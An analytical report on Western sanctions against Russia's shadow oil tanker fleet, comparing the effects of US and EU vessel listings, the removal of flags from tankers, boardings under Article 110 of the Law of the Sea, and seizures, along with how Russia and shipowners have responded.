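A full ban on services for Russian oil exports would have an immediate effect only if Russia couldn't quickly replace the Western-linked (G7+) tankers. In August 2026, these made up 161 of the 311 tankers that exported Russian oil. Over the previous year, about 12 tankers a month had entered the trade for the first time, and some of those were also Western-linked. At that pace, replacing all 161 would take more than a year. Russia could do it faster if existing ships changed insurers, or if high profits drew in more of the world's ordinary tankers.

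The replacements would probably be less safe. Almost half of the shadow tankers exporting Russian oil in August were at least 20 years old, and many had doubtful insurance. European coastal states would face a greater risk from the same trade and have no Western insurer or shipowner to question about it.

A ban would also remove an incentive for Russian exporters to accept lower prices, because Western tankers would stay unavailable however cheaply the oil sold. Under the cap, those tankers become available again once the price is low enough. In September 2024, when the cap was still $60, Urals averaged $60.83, and some cargoes sold for less than the cap. The share of Russian crude on Western-linked tankers rose from 16.2 percent that month to 24.8 percent in October, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *G7 crude tankers return to Russia*. Greek operators also returned when prices fell in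 July 2026.

However, this influence matters only if governments enforce the cap. At October's prices, Western companies that carried Urals on the basis of false attestations were helping Russia sell it at more than double the permitted price. A ban would be easier to enforce because investigators would have to prove only that the oil was Russian, not what the buyer paid. Transfers at sea can obscure the oil's origin, but a ship's visit to a Russian port is usually easier to discover than the price in a private contract.

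Wickenden and Levi suggest taxing the use of Western maritime services for Russian oil instead. The oil could keep flowing, and the revenue could support Ukraine. A fixed charge per barrel would rely much less on traders' honesty than a cap does, because governments would not need to know the oil's price. The charge would have to be low enough that exporters still preferred Western tankers to shadow tankers, so it would probably cost Russia less than a well-enforced cap.

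## What happens to a tanker after it is put on a sanctions list

A listing, also called a designation, applies to one ship, identified by its IMO number, whatever it is carrying, while a ban on services would apply to every tanker that carries Russian oil. Tankers usually move much less oil after they are listed, especially if the United States listed them. Russia's total oil exports have fallen far less, because other ships took over most of the cargoes.

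### What each listing forbids

According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *EU sanction designated vessels*, a ship on the EU's list may not enter EU ports, anchorages or locks. EU companies may not buy, charter, operate, crew, insure, finance, refuel, tow or repair it, and EU registries may not give it a flag. Pilots may still guide it for safety, and it may take refuge in an EU port in an emergency. The EU does not freeze the ship as an asset, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The EU’s 14th Sanctions Package and UK Shipping Sanction*.

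EU sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, companies formed under EU law, and ships under a member state's jurisdiction. The EU guidance in the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Targeted Vessels* (2026), published by a Maltese authority, gives the example of a shipbreaking yard outside the EU, which needs no EU permission to scrap a listed tanker if the deal has no connection to the EU, such as a payment through an EU bank. For the same reason, a Chinese port can refuel the tanker and an Indian refinery can buy its cargo. The EU listed the *Phoenix*, then called the *Kiwala*, in February 2025, and the ship has carried Russian oil since.

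A US listing blocks all of the listed party's property under American jurisdiction, and Americans generally may not deal with that party. The US government also threatens foreigners with secondary sanctions, which are penalties for doing business with a listed party. The Federal Register (2025) notice of the January 2025 listings marks entries with a warning of this risk. *Latest Developments of US Sanctions Against Russia*, from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, named ports, insurers and charterers among the companies at risk if they dealt with the newly listed ships. Seward & Kissel's *OFAC Announces Two New Waves of Sanctions Targeting Russia’s Oil Production* warned that foreign banks could face mandatory penalties if they knowingly facilitated significant transactions for any of almost 100 companies that the Treasury had relisted.

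A US listing can deter a port from accepting a tanker more than an EU listing does. A Chinese port operator that unloads a tanker listed by the United States could lose access to American banks, and with them most of its dollar business, a risk that the fee for one cargo doesn't justify. The operator may lose little by accepting a tanker that only the EU has listed.

The EU can also put some pressure on foreign companies. It can list a tug, a fuel barge or another tanker for working with a listed ship, and it has sanctioned foreign refineries that buy Russian oil. But this pressure is weaker on companies that do little business in Europe. Wickenden and Levi reported that Shandong Yulong, a Chinese refinery under EU and UK sanctions, increased its imports of Russian crude by 141 percent in August 2026.

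### The first tankers on the lists

The United States listed the first two tankers in October 2023. By May 2024 it had listed 40, and only one of them, the *SCF Primorye*, had loaded a cargo while on the list, according to gCaptain. Twenty-one belonged to Sovcomflot, and most of the others belonged to a company in the United Arab Emirates. The tankers lay empty off Vladivostok, in the Black Sea, near the Suez Canal and off China and South Korea, some for up to five months.

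One case suggests that the listings themselves kept tankers out of ordinary trade. The US removed the *Yasa Golden Bosphorus*, a Turkish-owned tanker, from its sanctions list in April 2024. The ship could then use standard insurance again, and within weeks it had loaded American crude.

The idle ships soon began to return. Bloomberg's Julian Lee, in *Russian Sanctions Fail To Curb Blacklisted Oil Tankers*, counted 72 tankers that the US, the UK or the EU had listed by October 2024. At least 21 of them had since loaded 24 cargoes of Russian oil: five before August, six in August, six in September and seven in the first ten days of October. The first deliveries had gone through without trouble, which probably reassured other buyers.

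Most of the returning ships were on the UK's list. Two-thirds of the tankers on that list were back at work, compared with 4 of the 39 on the US list. About a third of the crude cargoes went to India, which had previously been reluctant to accept listed ships.

Because so few ships were on the lists, Russia could use others. The United States made this harder on January 10, 2025, when it listed 183 vessels at once. The 143 tankers among them had carried an estimated 42 percent of Russia's seaborne oil exports, according to Baltic Exchange's *US sanctions against 183 vessels, 10 January 2025* (2025). Several of these tankers stopped off the coast of China instead of entering port.

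### Comparing US and EU listings

*The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations*, a May 2026 Kyiv School of Economics study by Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska, compared what happened to 144 shadow tankers that the US had listed but the EU had not with what happened to 195 that the EU had listed but the US had not. Leaving out ships on both lists helped to separate the effects of US and EU listings.

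The event study lined up each ship's record around the date of its listing. It measured activity in the 180 days before the listing and the 180 days after, leaving out the grace period in which companies could finish existing business. For ships that had been on a list long enough, it included another 180 days. It then compared the changes in the two groups.

| Measure | US: before | US: first 180 days | US: next 180 days | EU: before | EU: first 180 days | EU: next 180 days |
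|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude carried (million barrels a day) | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Crude per voyage day, change from before | – | −45% | −57% | – | −17% | −12% |
| Average crude voyage (days) | 20 | 38 | 39 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| Share of crude voyages with a transfer at sea | 3% | 73% | 50% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Destination ports for crude | 51 | 37 | 33 | 45 | 48 | 44 |
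| Refined products carried (million barrels a day) | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The amount of crude on US-listed tankers fell by 74 percent, then recovered to 40 percent below its starting level. On EU-listed tankers it first fell by 26 percent and ended up 50 percent below its starting level. *How US and EU Sanctions Are Reshaping Russia's Shadow Fleet Operations*, the researchers' summary of their study, gives the last figure as 55 percent, but the volumes in the study support 50.

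US-listed tankers also became much less efficient. Their average voyage nearly doubled in length, and on routes from the Black Sea it rose from 31 days to 60. Most of their voyages included transferring oil to another ship at sea, since a port that refuses a US-listed tanker may still accept its oil from another ship. EU-listed tankers kept sailing from port to port much as before, though their voyages became somewhat longer.

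The two groups also had different customers. India took 37 percent of the crude on US-listed tankers before they were listed and no more than 10 percent afterwards, but it continued to take more than half of the crude on EU-listed tankers. China's share of the crude on EU-listed tankers rose from 32 percent to over 40 percent, and more of that oil went to ports that serve independent refineries. Katinas and colleagues describe these refineries as more willing to take risky cargoes.

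Flags changed too, partly because some registries expel listed ships. Before the US group was listed, 59 percent of its crude traveled under Panama's flag. In the first 180 days afterwards, 27 percent traveled under Russia's flag and 20 percent under false flags linked to Comoros. In the next 180 days, Russia's share rose to 85 percent. The EU-listed ships spread out among registries such as Sierra Leone's and Cameroon's, and about 15 percent of their crude traveled under false flags. Even in the last period, only 1 percent of their crude traveled under Russia's flag.

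Both kinds of listing reduced shipments of refined products more than shipments of crude. US-listed tankers eventually carried 91 percent less than before, and EU-listed tankers 64 percent less. The US-listed ships delivered products to 96 ports before their listing and to 11 by the end. Their product voyages shortened from 41 days to 33 in the last period because longer routes had disappeared.

### How far to trust the comparison

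The study has no control group of unlisted tankers, so it can show whether one of the two listed groups declined more than the other, but not how much either would have declined anyway. For example, if prices fell and Russia moved some oil back to Western-linked tankers, both groups would have carried less even without a listing.

Governments also didn't choose ships at random. They probably prefer to list busy tankers, and an unusually busy tanker is likely to carry less later even if it isn't listed. The US group sailed shorter routes from the start, because the January 2025 round concentrated on exports from Russia's Pacific ports.

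Leaving out ships on both the US and EU lists may have exaggerated the effect of US listings, because US-listed tankers that stayed busy were more likely to be listed by the EU too and so drop out of the comparison. Ships were also grouped without regard to British listings, which may account for some of the "EU-only" effect.

Some of the effect may come from sanctions on other parts of the trade. On the day the United States listed the 183 ships, it also sanctioned the oil producers Gazprom Neft and Surgutneftegas and dozens of traders and insurance companies, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Intensifies Sanctions Against Russia by Targeting Russia’s Oil Production and Exports*. A tanker that usually carried Surgutneftegas oil might have lost its cargo even if the United States had not listed the ship.

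The study's figures for US-listed tankers also contradict each other. In the passage on ports, Katinas and colleagues report that China took 58 percent of the US group's crude before the listing, or 2.06 million barrels a day. That implies a total of about 3.55 million, twice the 1.71 million they report elsewhere. The same calculation gives about 1.05 million for the first 180 days after it and 0.40 million for the next 180, but their main totals are 0.44 and 1.02 million. These two periods appear to be swapped in one of the two places. The corresponding figures for EU-listed tankers match.

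The passage on ports is probably less reliable than the main totals, at least for the starting volume, because 3.55 million barrels a day would be almost all of Russia's seaborne crude. But if the main totals are the ones with the last two periods swapped, crude on US-listed tankers fell by 40 percent and then by 74 percent, with no recovery. US listings would then have remained the stronger measure, and the finding that EU listings eventually have more effect would be wrong.

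The later EU figure may also be less reliable because only some ships had been listed long enough to be counted in the last period, and the researchers don't explain whether they adjusted the totals for the missing ones. If they didn't, part of the change from 26 to 50 percent may just reflect the smaller number of ships.

An estimate from Kpler, a company that tracks commodity shipments, supports the finding that US listings have a larger initial effect. Kpler's *Assessing the impact of sanctions on Russia's shadow fleet* (2025) measured each tanker's work in ton-miles, the weight of its cargo multiplied by the distance it traveled. Ton-miles fell by an average of 70 percent after a US listing, and by 30 percent if only the EU or the UK had listed the ship. Katinas and colleagues found similar declines of 74 and 26 percent for the first 180 days. However, both studies compared ships with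 their own past, so their agreement doesn't make up for the missing control group. Kpler's estimate dates from October 2025, too early to show whether the US-listed ships later recovered.

Kpler's figures for India are perhaps the clearest evidence that buyers treat the lists differently. In the third quarter of 2025, tankers that only the EU or the UK had listed carried 18 percent of India's crude imports. US-listed tankers carried 0.5 percent, all of it on one ship that India allowed to unload a few days after the US listed it. Kpler suggests that buyers may be more cautious about US sanctions because they depend on the dollar for trade and financing.

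The United States can also withdraw this threat. In March 2026, after the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, the Treasury licensed the delivery of Russian oil already on tankers, including tankers it had blocked, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues Temporary Reprieve for Certain Russian-Origin Crude Oil Shipments* (2026). The Treasury extended the license in April, days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an extension, Fortune (2026) reported. A further extension, until June 17, covered the ships' insurance, fuel and classification, according to World Oil's *U.S. extends waiver for certain Russian oil cargo transactions* (2026). The license came 14 months after the large January 2025 round of sanctions, probably too late to explain much of the recovery in the study. But it helps explain why China and India bought record amounts of Russian oil in 2026, according to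 UA.News' *India and China Purchased Record Amounts of Russian Oil in 2026* (2026).

### Whether the trade shrank

In the study's last period, the two groups of tankers together carried about 1.7 million fewer barrels of crude a day than before they were listed. That is nearly half of the 3.7 million barrels a day that Russia exported in September 2025, according to Kpler. The comparison is rough because the 180-day periods fall on different dates for different ships, but Russia's exports would have fallen sharply if no other tankers had carried the oil.

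In the year to February 24, 2026, the fourth year of the war, Russia's crude exports fell by 6 percent, to 215 million tonnes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows*. They were still 6 percent higher than before the invasion of Ukraine.

At first, Russia could give the cargoes to shadow tankers that no government had listed, but few of those remain in the trade. In October 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 percent of Russia's seaborne oil and unlisted ones only about 3 percent, by Wickenden's figures. Western-linked tankers carried the rest. The shadow fleet as a whole moved about 3.6 million barrels of crude and products a day, 8 percent more than a year earlier, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker — November 2026* (2026).

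Listings still make the trade more expensive. If a listed tanker delivers 45 percent less crude per voyage day, Russia needs about 1.8 of them to deliver as much crude as one unlisted tanker. Old tankers are easy to find, but accelerators might not be, so a listing could do more harm to the owner of a data center at sea.

In the war's fourth year, Russia's revenue from crude exports fell by 18 percent, to €85.5 billion, while volume fell by 6 percent, so Russia received about 13 percent less per tonne. Isaac Levi, who co-wrote the analysis behind these figures, attributed the decline to new measures and stricter enforcement. But oil was plentiful that winter, so prices would probably have fallen even without new listings.

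In November 2025, Russia earned €489 million a day from fossil fuel exports, the least since the invasion began. Sanctioned tankers carried 65 percent of its crude that month, according to Raghunandan and Katinas (2025) in *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. The EU then listed more ships, but by October 2026 daily revenue had risen 54 percent to €754 million, the most since December 2022. Higher prices were the main reason. Wickenden and Levi estimated that the Hormuz crisis added €31 billion to Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue in its first six months.

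Ukrainian attacks on refineries also raised Russia's crude exports and reduced its fuel exports, because crude that a damaged refinery can't process goes abroad instead. From January to late November 2026, Russia shipped an average of 3.65 million barrels of crude a day by sea, the highest annual average since the invasion, according to Delo.ua's *Росія у 2026 році наростила морський експорт сирої нафти до максимуму* (2026). In October its exports of refined products were about a third lower than a year earlier, according to gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026).

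Attacks on Russian refineries make the steep fall in refined products on listed tankers harder to interpret. By September 2025, the attacks had shut down about 1.6 million barrels a day of refining capacity, so some listed tankers may have carried less fuel because Russia had less to sell.

Attacks on ports reduced crude shipments as well. *April 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026) reported that seaborne crude exports fell 24 percent month on month in April 2026, after drones struck export terminals. In August, crude loadings at Novorossiysk fell 58 percent from the month before, and the port loaded none for nine days in a row. Tuapse, once Russia's fourth-largest port for exporting refined products, loaded none from August to October.

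Ukraine paused its attacks for two weeks in October, and shipments quickly recovered. Loadings of refined products at Russian ports rose 24 percent that month. The number of tankers leaving Russia's Black Sea ports with crude rose from 24 in September to 33 in October, according to Babel's *Russia has significantly increased oil exports through the Black Sea*. Twenty-six of the 33 were under Ukrainian or Western sanctions.

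## Removing flags and boarding ships without nationality

A tanker on a Western sanctions list can still sail past the countries that listed it, because its flag protects it from foreign navies on the high seas. European diplomats have therefore pressed registries to remove listed tankers. Many of the removed ships then claimed flags that no state had granted them, which exposes them to boarding, because a warship may board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

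The *Jin Hui* went through each of these steps. Panama removed it from its register after the EU listed it, according to *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*, an article from the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian think tank. The tanker then began broadcasting a Syrian flag, but Syria's maritime authority told the IMO that it had not registered the ship. On May 3, 2026, the Swedish Coast Guard boarded the tanker south of Trelleborg, inside Sweden's territorial sea. Swedish authorities arrested the captain on suspicion of using false documents.

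### From a lost flag to a false one

The countries imposing sanctions have pressed Panama, Barbados, Cameroon and others to remove sanctioned tankers from their registries, according to *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026), a bulletin from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). At first, expelled ships moved to other registries. *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (Schuler, 2026) cites Windward data showing that more than 300 tankers in the Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan trades moved through lenient registries in 2025, often several in turn. As the pressure grew, those registries began expelling them too.

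The number of falsely flagged tankers in the Russian trade then rose from 15 in December 2024 to 138 in July 2025, according to CREA figures cited by PISM. It was down to 45 at the end of August 2026, the same as in June, according to CREA's *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026).

These monthly figures count ships, not the oil they delivered. *February 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Raghunandan and Wickenden, 2026) reported that 23 vessels delivered €800 million of Russian oil under false flags that month. Early in the month, Windward counted about 120 tankers in the Russian trade broadcasting flags from fraudulent registries, even though it included only ships over 180 meters long. Many of these were probably idle or still on their way to a buyer. The IMO's list of 580 falsely flagged ships is longer because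 it also covers ships outside the Russian oil trade.

In early 2026, 43 tankers, most of them previously stateless, joined Cameroon's register within 60 days, according to Windward's *Cameroon Pledges Crackdown on Ship Registry Flagging 13% of Dark Fleet Tankers*. The EU then also pressed Cameroon, which struck 39 ships off its register.

Losing their flags exposed these ships to boarding again. Hiru News' *Europe targets shadow fleet tankers falsely using Cameroon flag* (2026) reported that European navies had seized nine ships since the start of the year, five of them with Cameroonian flags.

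Other registries could still take in the ships that Cameroon expelled. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggests pressuring them through banks and insurers. The EU and Britain would publish a list of high-risk registries, based on factors such as inspection results, the age of their ships and how many sanctioned vessels they accept. Banks could then refuse business involving those flags. This would be faster than changing international money-laundering evaluations, and governments wouldn't have to limit it to UN sanctions. But it would have less effect on a registry whose customers already avoid Western banks.

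### What Article 110 permits

Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea starts from the rule that a warship may not board a foreign ship on the high seas. Unless another treaty gives it that power, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship:

- is engaged in piracy;
- is engaged in the slave trade;
- is making unauthorized broadcasts, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over them;
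- has no nationality; or
- has the same nationality as the warship, despite flying a foreign flag or refusing to show one.

Military aircraft and clearly marked government vessels, such as coast guard ships, may also use the right of visit if their state authorizes them. The right doesn't extend to boarding foreign warships or government ships on noncommercial service. It also exists in the exclusive economic zone, where it doesn't conflict with the coastal state's rights there.

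The visit has to begin with a check of the ship's right to fly its flag. The warship may send a boat under an officer's command to check the documents. If suspicion remains, the officer may examine the ship further, but must do so "with all possible consideration." If the suspicion is unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage.

None of the five suspicions in Article 110 concerns sanctions, the price of a cargo, a lack of insurance or computing. A foreign navy therefore couldn't use the article to visit a properly registered data center ship merely to find out who was using its chips.

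A false flag in a ship's past doesn't prove that its present flag is false. In February 2026 the Indian Coast Guard stopped three tankers from the Iranian trade about 100 nautical miles west of Mumbai. One of them, the *Al Jafzia*, was broadcasting Nicaragua's flag and had earlier falsely claimed Guyana's. The National Maritime Foundation argues that this history could justify the visit. But the officers would still have to establish that the Nicaraguan registration was false before they searched the ship. The lawfulness of a boarding can therefore depend on a quick answer from the registry.

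The Foundation argues that the rule against using two flags for convenience could also apply to a ship that is validly registered in one state but broadcasts another state's flag over AIS. The Convention predates AIS, so its text doesn't settle the question.

In June 2025, fourteen European countries declared that ships falsely claiming a flag have no right to freedom of navigation, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Actions to Further Counter the Shadow Fleet*. *European Nations Issue Warning to Russia-Linked Shadow Fleet* (Soon, 2026) reported that a group of fourteen warned in January 2026 that they would treat tankers as stateless if the ships sailed under more than one flag or lacked valid safety and insurance documents.

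Treating a ship as stateless because it lacks insurance would be hard to defend under the Convention, because nationality depends on registration. An uninsured ship keeps its nationality unless the flag state cancels its registration. The statement's wording, as Schuler quotes it, is more cautious: a ship with multiple or unclear flags "may be treated as a ship without nationality."

According to The National, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, cited a different legal basis in December 2026, the Article 111 rule on hot pursuit. But that rule wouldn't justify stopping a tanker that a patrol happened to meet in the middle of the Mediterranean.

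### From boarding to seizure

Article 110 covers how to check a ship's nationality but not what a navy may do with a ship that has none. Other articles of the Convention expressly allow seizure for piracy and, by certain states, for unauthorized broadcasting, but none does so for stateless ships.

The US Navy's legal handbook treats a stateless ship as subject to the jurisdiction of every country, because no country protects it. Some scholars agree, but others argue that the boarding state may only make sure that the ship is seaworthy and follows international rules. The treaty text favors the narrower view, because it explicitly allows states to seize other kinds of ships but not stateless ones. However, the main objection to seizing a foreign ship is usually that it violates the flag state's authority, and a stateless ship has no flag state. The National Maritime Foundation finds that states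 are increasingly acting on the American view, although they haven't reached a consensus.

Even if international law permits the seizure, a prosecutor needs an offense in domestic law. Article 110 allows a visit but doesn't create a crime or set a punishment. EU sanctions rarely provide the offense, because they don't apply to most shadow tankers' captains and owners. Prosecutors have therefore used other laws. Sweden investigated the *Jin Hui*'s captain over false documents, and France charged the *Boracay*'s captain with disobeying the French navy.

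Ordinary domestic laws can be difficult to apply far from shore. In the Indian case, police cited the penal code and laws on customs, petroleum and merchant shipping against a man connected with the *Asphalt Star*, another of the three tankers. The allegations included falsifying AIS signals and illegally distributing diesel. The Foundation questions whether these laws apply to a foreign ship so far from the coast, especially one that wasn't bound for India. Britain and the Netherlands have been considering laws that would expressly authorize them to board, seize and confiscate shadow tankers.

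### What happened to the ships

PISM counted 18 interventions or attempted interventions against oil tankers between December 2024 and August 2026. European states, mainly France and Sweden, carried them out, along with the EU's Mediterranean naval mission, IRINI. Most of the tankers were suspected of having no valid flag. The interventions usually led to temporary detention in port, fines and proceedings against captains, so most owners eventually got their ships back.

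Belgium boarded the *Ethera* in the North Sea in early March 2026, with French air support. The tanker was falsely claiming Guinea's flag, and the case led to a €10 million fine. A mid-sized tanker carrying Russian oil could earn $88,000 a day in August, so the fine equals about four months' income at that rate.

France has used similar settlements. Its navy seized the *Grinch* in the western Mediterranean on January 22, 2026, on suspicion of flying a false flag. A tanker that France had boarded, apparently the *Grinch*, was free to leave in February after a penalty of several million euros, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*. In May, France boarded the *Tagor* off Brittany, citing its repeated switches between the flags of Madagascar, the Marshall Islands and Panama. In June, it boarded the *Deliver* off Sicily. These dates come from Großwald's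 *Baltic Sea Security* (2026), a chronicle of incidents in the region.

British forces led their first boarding on June 14, 2026, in the English Channel. The *Smyrtos* had loaded about 700,000 barrels of oil at the Russian port of Ust-Luga ten days earlier. Cameroon said it had removed the tanker from its register on May 25, according to USM's *Cameroon demands removal of mention of its flag* (2026), so the ship was already stateless when it loaded. Morgan's *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (2026) explains how Britain combined the two kinds of law. Article 110 gave the right to board, and Britain's sanctions regulations and the Policing and Crime Act gave the basis for detention and investigation. The Royal Navy took the ship to Weymouth Bay with its cargo still aboard.

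Two Swedish cases show how much the result depends on the cargo and the flag. In August 2026, Sweden's Supreme Court confirmed that authorities could hand the *Caffa*, a cargo ship with a false Guinean flag, to Ukraine, which wanted it for a war-crimes case over grain from occupied territory. Swedish officers had also boarded the tanker *Sea Owl I* in March, when it was under Comoros's flag, but that case involved no comparable crime. The owner got the tanker released in October by obtaining a flag from Equatorial Guinea, whose registry was more lenient.

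A valid flag doesn't protect a ship from every kind of enforcement. Sweden also boarded the *Hui Yuan*, a Panamanian-flagged bulk carrier, for dumping coal residue. Finland acted against the *Eagle S*, a tanker flagged in the Cook Islands, because of damage to submarine cables. On December 25, 2024, the ship dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers in Finland's exclusive economic zone and damaged five cables. According to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the crew gave Finnish officials false information about the anchor after the first cable was damaged, and continued the voyage. Finnish authorities urged the crew to enter territorial waters and boarded the ship there.

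The Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges against the captain and two officers in October 2025, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. It treated the damage as an "incident of navigation" under Article 97, which would leave prosecution to the flag state or the home countries of the accused. On August 27, 2026, the Court of Appeal mostly overturned that decision and reopened the case. It agreed with the lower court that the effects of the acts had occurred in Finland, but did not accept that the Convention barred a Finnish prosecution. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S* (2026) noted that the Supreme Court could hear a further appeal if it granted leave.

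In May 2025, Estonia tried to inspect the *Jaguar*, a tanker that Gabon and Guinea-Bissau had both removed from their registers. The crew refused to follow the Estonian navy's orders. Russia sent a Su-35 fighter jet, and Estonia abandoned the operation, according to Reuters' *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia’s shadow fleet* (2026). Estonia had a strong legal case for boarding, but it was of little use once the inspection risked a clash with Russian forces.

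The United States has gone further than the Europeans. It seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela in December 2025, and by February 9, 2026, it had intercepted eight tankers linked to Venezuelan oil. Its most disputed case was the *Bella 1*, which had falsely claimed Guyana's flag. The ship evaded the US Coast Guard's first attempt to board it, joined Russia's register during the voyage and took the name *Marinera*. American forces seized it in January 2026 between Iceland and Britain.

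Britain, which supported the operation, agreed with the United States that a ship couldn't gain a new nationality in the middle of a pursuit. Russia insisted that the registration was valid and condemned the seizure. The Convention's ban on changing flags during a voyage has an exception for "a real transfer of ownership or change of registry," which gives Russia an argument. But if a change on paper mid-voyage were enough, the rule would hardly restrict anyone. The Americans also had a domestic warrant for civil forfeiture, which alleged links to Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Civil forfeiture targets the ship itself, so the owner can lose it, whereas an owner who is fined gets the ship back.

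EU naval missions have the least power over the ships they board. PISM notes that neither IRINI nor Atalanta, the mission in the Red Sea and western Indian Ocean, can legally detain ships in EU ports. IRINI personnel boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean on November 13, 2026, and found that its flag was false. The tanker, which had carried Russian oil in May, was allowed to continue westward, according to The Insider (2026).

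On December 1, Spanish commandos from Atalanta boarded the *Soufia 1* about 70 nautical miles off Oman. The ship was empty, and its crew of 24 cooperated. The team photographed the documents, and the mission confirmed that the ship had no flag, then let it sail on. These checks give other governments evidence to use if the ship enters their waters, but don't keep it out of the trade.

### Counting the boardings

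Official and press totals differ because they count different actions. Officers can board a tanker, check its papers and leave, or take control of it and bring it to port. A "seizure" may be only a temporary detention, while an "interdiction" can be either a short check or a lasting seizure.

| Total | Period | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | December 2024–August 2026 | Completed and attempted interventions against tankers by European states and IRINI | PISM |
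| 18 | By December 4, 2026 | Inspections of suspected shadow vessels, as announced by Barrot | The National |
| 6 | Mid-2025–December 2026 | Boardings by France | The National |
| 9 | December 2025–February 9, 2026 | Interdictions of stateless tankers, eight of them by the United States | Schuler |
| 9 | January–June 25, 2026 | Boardings by European navies, leaving out coast guards | Großwald |
| 9 | January–early July 2026 | Ships seized by the French, Belgian, British and Swedish navies | Hiru News |
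| More than 12 | January–December 1, 2026 | Tankers seized by European countries | Reuters |
| 6 | May–mid-November 2026 | Boardings by IRINI to check flags | The Insider |

The two totals of 18 probably match by chance, since PISM stopped counting in August and included failed attempts. The European totals of nine also seem to cover different ships. Großwald leaves out Sweden's coast guard, while Hiru News includes Swedish seizures and reports three IRINI inspections separately. Adding the rows would count many ships more than once.

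By any of these measures, a tanker is unlikely to be boarded. PISM's total averages slightly less than one European intervention a month, while about 150 shadow tankers exported Russian oil in August 2026. The threat of boarding could still affect many more owners than those whose ships are boarded, because they don't know which ship a navy will choose.

### How Russia and the shipowners responded

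After the *Smyrtos* operation, several tankers began to avoid Britain's exclusive economic zone, and some traffic moved to the Arctic while that route was open for the season. Other tankers took the longer route around Africa, partly to avoid inspections in the Mediterranean and partly because of Ukrainian attacks. These detours take more time and fuel. About 40 percent of Russia's oil shipments still passed through the Baltic and North Seas in July 2026, according to figures that PISM cites. Tanker traffic off Germany increased after Sweden detained several ships, which suggests that strict enforcement by one country pushes some tankers into its neighbors' waters.

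PISM reports that the owners of many ships now replace a false registration with a genuine one, such as Sierra Leone's or Equatorial Guinea's, before the ships enter European waters. By Windward's count, July 2026 was the first month in which no ship without a valid flag loaded oil at Russia's Baltic ports. Boardings probably encouraged this change, which made the campaign against false flags look more successful but left navies with fewer ships they could lawfully board.

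Some tankers moved to Russia's own register. Windward counted nearly 70 that began broadcasting Russia's flag between May 2025 and February 2026, 40 of them after the boardings that began in December. About half of these ships belonged to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, so the move made little difference to their secrecy. Windward expected at least 120 more tankers to follow within months.

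That forecast appears to have been too high. France's foreign ministry said that more than 100 shadow vessels joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026, according to UNN's *France and Britain are gathering allies in Paris* (2026). RUSI also found that the shift to Russia's register slowed after January 2026. Some experts cited by RUSI think Russia mainly wanted to protect ships in the Caribbean from the American campaign against Venezuelan oil, which would explain why the rush was brief.

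Russia has also used its armed forces to protect tankers. Its frigate *Admiral Grigorovich* escorted some through the English Channel, and armed guards have traveled on others. In April 2026, Estonia's navy commander said the country would no longer board shadow tankers in its exclusive economic zone, because Russia now kept two or three armed patrols in the Gulf of Finland. Russia's military presence has therefore deterred boardings in at least one place without Russia having to fight over a tanker.

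On August 12, President Vladimir Putin mentioned the *Smyrtos* and the *Deliver*, called the European operations piracy, and threatened to "respond symmetrically." Russia detained a Cypriot-flagged cargo ship, the *Västerbotten*, on October 1, but inside its own territorial sea, and Estonian officials described the stop as an inspection within Russia's rights. By early November, Russia had not stopped a European merchant ship outside its waters, according to Großwald.

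### Two readings of the Russian flag

A valid Russian registration is a serious obstacle to a navy that wants to board a tanker, because it removes the suspicion that the ship is stateless. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian defense think tank ICDS, attributes every successful boarding so far to doubts about a ship's nationality. ICDS is right that European enforcement depends heavily on such doubts, but the *Eagle S* is an exception, since Finland boarded it in territorial waters over suspected cable damage.

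RUSI adds that Russian-flagged tankers are even less likely to use Western insurance, finance or certification. A ban on those services would then affect fewer ships, and Western officials would have fewer companies to question. Russian officials would also be responsible for safety checks on old tankers that Russia needs for its exports. A government that boarded such a ship would risk a direct confrontation with Russia, as the *Marinera* case showed.

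ICDS nevertheless sees an advantage in tankers joining Russia's register. Russia had previously exposed European coasts to the risk of a spill while denying any link to the ships. Once it registers a tanker, it takes on a flag state's duties. If the tanker causes a disaster, the affected country can hold Russia to account for failing in those duties, instead of trying to find the owner behind a shell company. ICDS therefore argues that Europe should keep up the pressure even if more tankers move to the Russian flag.

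When a tanker registers in Russia, other states immediately lose the right to board it, but they benefit from Russia's responsibility for the ship only if someone can enforce it. The Convention gives a coastal state little power over a flag state that neglects its duties, and Russia could refuse to pay. Still, Russia seems to see a risk in registering these tankers. It lobbied hard for a seat on the IMO's governing council in 2025, and RUSI thinks Russia is unlikely to register most of the fleet because a major spill would harm its standing there and expose it to direct liability. The slowdown since January is consistent with this, but also with the explanation about Venezuela.

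### What detention costs and what governments promised in Paris

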